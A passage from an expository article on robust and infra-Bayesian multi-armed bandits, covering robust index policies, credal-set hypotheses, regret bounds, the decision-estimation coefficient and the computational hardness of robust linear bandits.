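3. With these fees, no policy can make a profit in the worst case. The index policy breaks even, because it leaves an arm only when the arm's index has reached a new low.
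4. Each arm's fees can only go down. By always choosing the arm with the highest fee, the index policy pays the largest fees first, so its discounted total of fees is the highest possible.

When the learner trusts the model and β = 0.9, the fee for the good-or-bad arm is 0.91 per pull. If the arm is good, the learner keeps 0.09 per round, for a discounted total of 0.91. If the arm is bad, the learner loses 0.91 once, and the fee drops to 0. The two cases are equally likely, so the learner breaks even on average.

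### Optimism and pessimism in the same index

Treetanthiploet illustrates the robust index with two biased coins that pay £1 for heads. The first has come up heads in 2 out of 3 tosses, and the second in 2,000 out of 3,000. Most people prefer the second coin for a single toss, because they know more about it. With a million tosses to make, it makes sense to try the first coin, which might be much better. An arm's index is therefore its estimated mean, plus a premium for what the learner can discover, minus a penalty for uncertainty.

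In the numerical model, nature may use any chance of heads in a *credible set*, a range that contains the true value with a chosen posterior probability. With an 80 per cent range, the lowest chance of heads is about 0.32 for the first coin and about 0.66 for the second. For a single toss these figures are the indices, so the robust learner picks the second coin. The coins' classical Gittins indices are nearly equal in this case because they include no deduction for uncertainty.

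The good-or-bad arm makes it possible to calculate where caution gives way to curiosity. If p is the lowest permitted probability that the arm is good, its robust index is

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − β)).

Suppose the learner's estimate is 1/2, but nature may choose anything from 0.3 to 0.7. A learner who cares only about the present round (β = 0) gives the arm an index of 0.3. The index rises to 0.46 at β = 0.5, which is below the estimate, and to 0.81 at β = 0.9, which is well above it. The learner switches from pessimism to optimism at about β = 0.57. A patient learner can also be pessimistic if the range is wide enough. With a range from 0.05 to 0.95, the index at β = 0.9 is only 0.34.

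Cohen and Treetanthiploet find both kinds of behaviour in their numerical example and report that the policy compares well with existing methods. Treetanthiploet's simulation used 50 arms, each with a fixed winning probability, and gave the learner ten initial observations of each arm. Each run lasted 10,000 rounds. The simulation compared the policy with UCB, Thompson sampling and a greedy policy, using discount factors of 0.95 and 0.9999 and credible sets from 1 to 98 per cent. Because the winning probabilities never changed, it tests how well a cautious learner explores, but not how it copes with an adversarial nature.

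### Low rewards or high regret

In these models, nature tries to keep the learner's reward low. Cohen and Treetanthiploet contrast this with the usual adversarial bandit, in which nature tries to make the learner's *regret* high. To keep the reward low, nature would make every arm's reward 0 if it could, but this would cause no regret.

Savage objected that maximising the smallest reward can leave the learner with no reason to learn, and his objection applies here too. If nature may give the good-or-bad arm any probability from 0 to 1 of being good, the arm's robust index is 0, and the learner will never choose it over an arm whose reward is always 0.01. This policy is the best in the worst case, but if the arm is good, the learner gets 0.99 less per round than it would by choosing that arm. Under Exp3's regret guarantee, such a loss could not continue.

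*Stochastic Control Approach to the Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, Treetanthiploet's 2021 thesis, adds that in the usual adversarial bandit, past observations give no information about the next reward. In the robust index model, nature chooses from a set that can shrink as the learner gathers data. An arm the learner knows well then has an index close to its true mean. An arm it never tries keeps its wide set and therefore a low index, which discourages the learner from trying it.

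## What if each arm has a set of possible reward distributions?

In the robust index models, the learner knows from the start which probabilities nature may use. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) drops that assumption. Each arm has a fixed *credal set*, a closed convex set of probability distributions over outcomes, and the learner doesn't know what is in it. In each round the learner pulls an arm, nature picks any distribution from that arm's set, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from it. Nature's choice can change from round to round and depend on the whole history. The outcome determines the reward but can include other information. For example, it might include a patient's trait as well as whether the treatment worked.

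The learner knows a class of *hypotheses*, each of which assigns a credal set to every arm. At least one hypothesis is true, meaning that nature always chooses an arm's reward distribution from the set that hypothesis assigns to it. A hypothesis can therefore be true without fully describing the environment. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe its own movements fairly well, but the people around it are much harder to predict and may react to what it did earlier. The robot can learn the predictable part and leave a wide set of possibilities for the rest.

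### The worst expected reward

An arm's *lower prevision* is its smallest expected reward over the distributions in its credal set:

v(x) = min over P in the set of arm x of E_P[reward].

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) credits the philosopher Isaac Levi with establishing the use of sets of probabilities to represent beliefs, and the statistician Peter Walley with the standard theory of lower previsions. The benchmark v is the largest lower prevision of any arm, and regret is T·v minus the learner's expected total reward.

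Suppose a success gives a reward of 1 and a failure gives 0. Arm 1's chance of success can be anything from 0.4 to 0.9, and arm 2's anything from 0.5 to 0.6. The lower previsions are 0.4 and 0.5, so arm 2 sets the benchmark. Over 1,000 rounds, it guarantees an expected reward of at least 500, compared with 400 for arm 1. Arm 1 may well succeed more often, and would do so 65 per cent of the time, against 55 per cent for arm 2, if nature spread its choices evenly over each range. But the credal sets don't specify how often nature uses the low end.

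Mixing the arms doesn't raise the guarantee, since nature sees which arm the learner has drawn. But the learner isn't penalised for pulling arm 1 while nature chooses favourable distributions for it. If arm 1 succeeds 80 per cent of the time, a learner who pulls it for 1,000 rounds has a regret of −300.

### Which hypotheses the learner has to refute

Now suppose the learner knows arm 2's range but has two hypotheses about arm 1's, either 0.4 to 0.9 or 0.7 to 0.9. If the narrower range is correct, arm 1 is worth at least 0.7, so an optimistic learner pulls it.

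Suppose the wide range is correct. If nature makes arm 1 succeed 80 per cent of the time forever, the outcomes fit both hypotheses and the learner never finds out how low the success rate could have been. This does the learner no harm, since it earns 0.8 per round against a benchmark of 0.5. If nature lowers the rate to 0.4, the learner falls short of the benchmark by 0.1 per round, but it also starts to see too many failures for the narrow range. In a run of a million rounds, with a test strict enough to make a false alarm very unlikely, the learner needs about 150 pulls to reject the narrow range, and it loses about 15 in total over those pulls.

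The same reasoning gives a bound for any class of N hypotheses:

1. The learner acts on the hypothesis with the highest benchmark among those it hasn't refuted. The true one is very probably still there, so the chosen hypothesis has a benchmark of at least v.
2. It pulls the arm that is best under that hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the expected reward in every round is at least its benchmark.
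3. The learner discards the hypothesis once the total reward from n such rounds is more than √(n ln T) too low. Azuma's inequality makes this very unlikely for a true hypothesis.
4. Each hypothesis therefore costs at most about √(n ln T), and all of them together at most about √(NT ln T).

With two hypotheses and a million rounds, this bound is about 5,300. Exp3 has a better bound, about 3,100, and needs no hypotheses. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) note in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that with finitely many arms, the problem reduces to an adversarial bandit. It makes no difference that nature can see the arm, because a plan for responding to each arm is just a list of rewards. Hypotheses become valuable when there are too many arms to try separately and the outcomes of one arm carry information about the others.

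The class of hypotheses also determines how well the learner exploits a weak opponent. Appel and Kosoy point out that several hypotheses can be true at once, and the regret bound applies to each of them. If nature always makes arm 1 succeed 80 per cent of the time, the narrow-range hypothesis is also true, so the learner must earn nearly 0.7 per round rather than just 0.5. In the 2×2 running example, adding the hypothesis that nature tosses a fair coin would raise the learner's benchmark from 2/9 to 1/3 whenever that hypothesis was true.

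### Hypotheses written as equations

Kosoy's main results concern hypotheses expressed as linear equations. Nature may use exactly the outcome distributions that satisfy the equations for the chosen arm. The equations must be linear both in the outcome probabilities and in the unknown numbers that make up the hypothesis.

An ordinary stochastic linear bandit is a special case. There an arm is a vector x, its expected reward is θᵀx, and the learner doesn't know θ. Let the outcome be the reward y itself, with the single equation

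E[y] − θᵀx = 0.

Nature can change how much the rewards vary but not their mean, so the lower prevision of each arm is θᵀx and the regret is the usual one.

The example with the ranges 0.4 to 0.9 and 0.5 to 0.6 doesn't fit this form. If the learner sees only a reward, a linear equation either fixes the mean or doesn't restrict it, and a range needs inequalities. But ranges do arise from equations when the outcome has another part that nature controls. Suppose every reward in the running example is 1 or 0, with A_ij as the probability of a 1, and the outcome consists of nature's column and the reward. For arm i, the equations are

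P(column j and reward 1) = A_ij × P(column j), one for each column.

Nature chooses the column probabilities freely, so the expected reward can be anything from 0 to 2/3 for arm 1 and from 0 to 1/3 for arm 2.

Both lower previsions are 0 instead of the game value of 2/9, because nature sees the arm before picking its column. To recover the usual matrix game, Kosoy treats every mixed strategy as an arm, so nature sees only the probabilities. A_ij in the equations then becomes the average of column j under the mixed strategy.

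| Probability of row 1 | Expected reward, depending on nature | Lower prevision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/6 to 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 1/3 | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| 0 | 0 to 1/3 | 0 |

At the minimax mixture the range shrinks to a single point. The game now has infinitely many arms but still only four unknown numbers.

### What the regret depends on

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, follows the optimistic pattern. The learner picks the remaining hypothesis with the highest benchmark and keeps pulling the best arm under it. When the average outcome strays too far from anything nature could produce under that hypothesis, the learner discards the hypotheses that don't fit and picks again. Appel and Kosoy summarise the resulting regret bound as

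Z² × (1 + 1/s) × R × √(WT),

apart from logarithmic factors. Z is the number of dimensions of the space of hypotheses, and W is the number of dimensions of the space in which the equations take their values, which is roughly the number of equations. R acts as a generalised condition number, the standard measure of how strongly a system of equations magnifies errors. The number of arms and the number of outcomes don't appear.

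The remaining parameter, s, is the sine of an angle. It is small if the solutions of the equations only graze the edge of the set of possible distributions. The learner then has to know the hypothesis far more precisely to predict the worst-case reward. For example, suppose the expected outcome is a point in a disc of radius 1, the reward is its horizontal coordinate, and the hypothesis fixes its height. At height 0, the lowest reward nature can force is −1, and an error of 0.005 in the height changes it by only about 0.00001. At height 0.995, where s is about 0.1, the lowest reward is about −0.1, and raising the height by 0.005 changes it to 0.

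No learner can improve on √T in the worst case. Kosoy and Pathak derive this from a known lower bound for stochastic linear bandits, which applies here because nature can imitate any such bandit by using the same distribution every time. Kosoy also proves lower bounds for some special cases.

Kosoy also proves a logarithmic bound for problems with a suitable gap, but a gap between the arms' lower previsions isn't always enough. Suppose arm 1 always gives a reward of 1/2, while arm 2 has a lower prevision of only 0.25 but nature makes it give 1/2 − 1/√T. If the class includes the hypothesis that arm 2 guarantees slightly more than 1/2, T rounds are too few to refute it reliably. An optimistic learner may then pull arm 2 in every round and get √T less total reward than arm 1 would have given.

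### The decision-estimation coefficient

Appel and Kosoy ask more broadly which classes of hypotheses a learner can learn at all. They adapt the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021 for models that give each arm a single distribution. This coefficient measures how much reward per round the learner must risk when its current estimate is nearly indistinguishable from several hypotheses.

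The measure of closeness is the Hellinger distance. For two distributions P and Q over finitely many outcomes, its square is

1 − Σ √(P(o)Q(o)), summed over the outcomes o.

For example, the distance between success chances of 0.4 and 0.6 is about 0.02. With credal sets, the distance has to be measured in one direction, from the estimate to the nearest member of the set. An estimate of 0.8 is at distance 0 from both the wide and the narrow range for arm 1, since nature could produce it under either.

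To define the coefficient, take an estimate and a small number ε. The learner chooses the probabilities of the arms. An opponent then puts weights on the hypotheses, adding up to at most 1, and tries to make the weighted average of

(the hypothesis's benchmark) − (the learner's expected reward according to the estimate)

as large as possible. The opponent's weights must keep the average squared distance between estimate and hypothesis, over the arms the learner pulls, at or below ε². The coefficient is the smallest value to which the learner can hold this average. Appel and Kosoy call this version "fuzzy", because the opponent may use a distant hypothesis if it gives it a small weight.

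Suppose arm 1 always pays 1/2, and the learner estimates that arm 2 pays 0.4. Either the estimate is exactly right, or arm 2 guarantees at least 0.6. A learner who never pulls arm 2 can't distinguish the two, and risks 0.1 per round. If it pulls arm 2 with probability p, it gives up 0.1p when the estimate is right, but the opponent can put a weight of at most about ε²/(0.02p) on the other hypothesis. The total is therefore

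0.1p + 0.1 × ε²/(0.02p).

With ε² = 0.001, the best p is about 0.22 and the coefficient is about 0.045. If ε² is a hundred times smaller, both fall by a factor of ten. So the learner tests arm 2 less often as its estimates become more reliable.

The learner's algorithm forms an estimate in every round, solves this small game and draws an arm from the solution. With probability at least 1 − δ, let the squared estimation errors add up to at most β, and let the estimates overstate the rewards by at most α in total. Then

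regret ≤ 2T × (the worst coefficient for ε = √(β/T)) + α + 2Tδ.

Ordinary models don't need a separate α because accurate estimates can't overstate the rewards by much, but with credal sets they can. Suppose an arm's mean reward is guaranteed to be at least 0.7, and nature always makes the reward 0.8. An estimate of 0.9 is perfectly accurate by the one-way distance, but it is 0.1 too high in every round.

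Appel and Kosoy control both errors with an imaginary prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's estimate lies far outside the hypothesis's credal sets. Another bettor, a pessimist, profits if the estimate overstates the rewards. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can profit indefinitely, because its wealth would eventually exceed the total, so neither kind of error can persist. With 100 hypotheses, a million rounds and δ of one in a million, the bounds are about 19 for β and 6,900 for α.

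They also prove a lower bound in terms of the same coefficient, but it doesn't match the upper bound. If estimation is easy, the rates compare as follows.

| Coefficient shrinks like | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | The theorem doesn't apply |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

This settles which classes are learnable, meaning that regret grows like T raised to some exponent below 1. A class is learnable if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and the learner can keep its estimation errors low. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no algorithm can learn the class in this sense.

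For linear equations, this approach reduces the factor Z² in Kosoy's bound to Z. The bound is still loose for a matrix game. If the outcome consists of the column and the reward, Z is KM + 1 and W is M, so the bound is of order KM√(MT) even before accounting for R and s. UCB for matrix games uses the problem's special structure to achieve √(KMT), up to logarithmic factors. The general method is more useful where no such specialised result exists. In episodic robust Markov decision processes, it improves the growth of regret from T^(2/3) to √T, where T is the number of episodes, without requiring the learner to see nature's actions.

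### Can a computer carry out the policy?

Appel and Kosoy bound the number of rounds the learner needs, but not the time it takes to compute its next arm. Their algorithm has to solve a game over every arm and every hypothesis, which is infeasible if there are trillions of them. The forum post *linear infra bayesian bandits* suggested that the linear case probably lacked an efficient algorithm only because nobody had got around to finding one. Kosoy and Pathak have now found one for a special case and shown that slight generalisations of that case are intractable.

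They call a learner *computationally efficient* if its computing time grows at most polynomially with T and the length of the problem's description, and its regret is at most T^(1−α) times a polynomial in that length, for some fixed α above 0. The second condition prevents a learner from postponing an exponentially long calculation until so many rounds have passed that the calculation's running time counts as polynomial in T.

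In the tractable case, the arms x fill one ball and the outcomes y fill another. The reward is aᵀx + bᵀy, with known a and b. The average outcome satisfies equations Cy + Bx + d = 0, where the learner doesn't know B, C or d. These equations confine the vector w = (1, x, y) to an unknown flat subspace. The learner explores that subspace as follows:

1. It keeps a matrix V that records the directions it has seen so far. The quantity p(x, y) = wᵀV⁻¹w is small for familiar combinations of arm and outcome, and larger for unfamiliar ones.
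2. It gives each arm the score min over y of (reward + λ·p(x, y)), with λ about √T, and pulls the arm with the highest score. The score is pessimistic about outcomes that nature has shown it can produce, and optimistic about the rest.
3. It keeps pulling that arm until n·p(x, ȳ) reaches 1, where ȳ is the average of the n outcomes since it chose the arm.
4. It adds n·w̄w̄ᵀ to V, where w̄ = (1, x, ȳ), and chooses a new arm.

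Each update at least doubles the determinant of V, so there can't be many. With two-dimensional arms and outcomes, the learner makes at most about 96 updates in a million rounds. Each stretch between updates adds regret of order λ, plus regret of order 1/λ for each round in it. The total is of order λ log T + T/λ, which is about √T for the chosen λ. The learner may never discover some directions of the subspace, but only ones that nature never uses.

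An earlier version of the algorithm used stretches of fixed length n and had to finish each one even after the outcomes had become clearly unlike earlier ones. Its regret was of order n + T/√n, or T^(2/3) for the best n. Kosoy and Pathak report that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, improved this to √T when they gave it their notes. The constants are still so large that, in the two-dimensional case with rewards between −1 and 1, the proved bound exceeds the largest possible loss until about 200 billion rounds, even with the most favourable s.

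The hardest computation is step 2, which maximises over arms a minimum over outcomes. Duality turns the inner minimum into a maximum, leaving a single maximisation with six quadratic constraints, however many dimensions the balls have. A 2016 theorem by Daniel Bienstock gives a polynomial-time method for such problems, but the method depends on the balls having no corners.

| Change to the tractable case | Result |
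|---|---|
| The arms form a simplex, like the mixed strategies of a matrix game | Still easy, by running Exp3 on the corners |
| The arms form another shape with flat sides, such as a cube | NP-hard |
| The outcomes form a simplex | NP-hard |
| The coefficients of y in the equations may depend on the arm | NP-hard |

An efficient learner for any of the NP-hard cases would yield fast randomised algorithms for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists consider impossible. The third row is a serious limitation, because a simplex is the natural shape whenever the list of possible outcomes is finite.

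The proof for the cube uses MAX-CUT, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. An arm gives each point a number between −1 and 1. The outcome has one coordinate for each link, which must equal the difference between the numbers at its two endpoints times a small constant, and one extra coordinate, which is the reward. Nature makes the reward as low as possible, but the outcome has to stay inside a ball, so large differences leave less room for a low reward. The learner therefore does best by assigning 1 to one group and −1 to the other, with as many links as possible between them. In a square of four points and four links, grouping opposite corners puts all four links between the groups and guarantees a reward of −0.968, while grouping neighbours puts only two links between them and guarantees −0.984.

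Here the difficulty is in *planning*, which means finding the best arm when the hypothesis is already known. A learner with low regret would solve the planning problem too. One could run it in a simulation where nature always gives the worst permitted outcome, then take the arm it chose in a randomly selected round. That arm is probably close to the best.

Learning can also be hard when planning is trivial. Kosoy and Pathak's example amounts to choosing a team of k people from n candidates, where the reward is the share of pairs in the team who get along. Under each hypothesis, the members of one particular team are all sure to get along, and nature decides whether each other pair does. A learner who knew the hypothesis would pick that team. Suppose that nature shows the learner the same complete list of compatible pairs after every round. The list contains all the information the learner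 needs, since any team whose members all get along earns the full reward. But finding such a team is the clique problem, which is NP-hard, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 people from 100.
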